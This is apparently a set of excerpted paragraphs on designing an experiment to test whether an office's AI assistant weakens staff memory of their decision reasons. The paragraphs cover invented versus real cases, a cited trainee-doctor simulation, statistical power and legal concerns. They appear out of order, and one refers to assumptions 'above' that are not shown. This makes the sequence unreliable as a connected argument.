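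The cases should be invented because, as Trattner argues, nobody should withhold assistance from people who are making real, high-stakes decisions and would normally be entitled to it. *The Influence of Large Language Model-Generated Artificial Intelligence Risk Estimates* reports a simulation of about this size, in which 20 trainee doctors answered questions on synthetic breast-imaging cases that experts had reviewed. According to the paper, language models make it affordable to write realistic cases in large numbers. Its results may not generalise, because the sample was small and the trainees read descriptions instead of looking at the scans.

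The office would find out roughly how much better its staff do than colleagues who only read the file. If staff don't do clearly better after six weeks, the office has little reason to rely on their memory at appeals and good reason to have them write down more when they make the decision. The interviews would also show how often people say "I noticed" about something the assistant had pointed out.

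But with the variation assumed above, and even if all twenty people came back, the comparison between cases decided with and without AI would reliably detect only differences of about 19 points or more, which is one and a half reasons out of eight. The experiment could easily miss a smaller harm, so the office could not claim that its assistant doesn't harm memory. The office also could not measure any effect on general skill, because everyone would have worked both ways, and some people might carry habits from one way of working into the other. The experiment would not show whether writing down the reasons had helped people remember them, what a saved transcript would have added, or whether another office would get the same result.

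Invented cases also have no claimant waiting for an answer. To see what people remember of real decisions, the office could ask staff to dictate their reasons for one randomly chosen case a week, seal the recordings, and question some of the staff six weeks later. Everyone could keep using the assistant, but there would be no comparable cases decided without it, so the office could not tell whether the AI had caused any forgetting. The office's lawyers would first have to check whether a claimant who appeals could demand the recording. Staff would also need a firm promise that managers would not use their answers to assess them.
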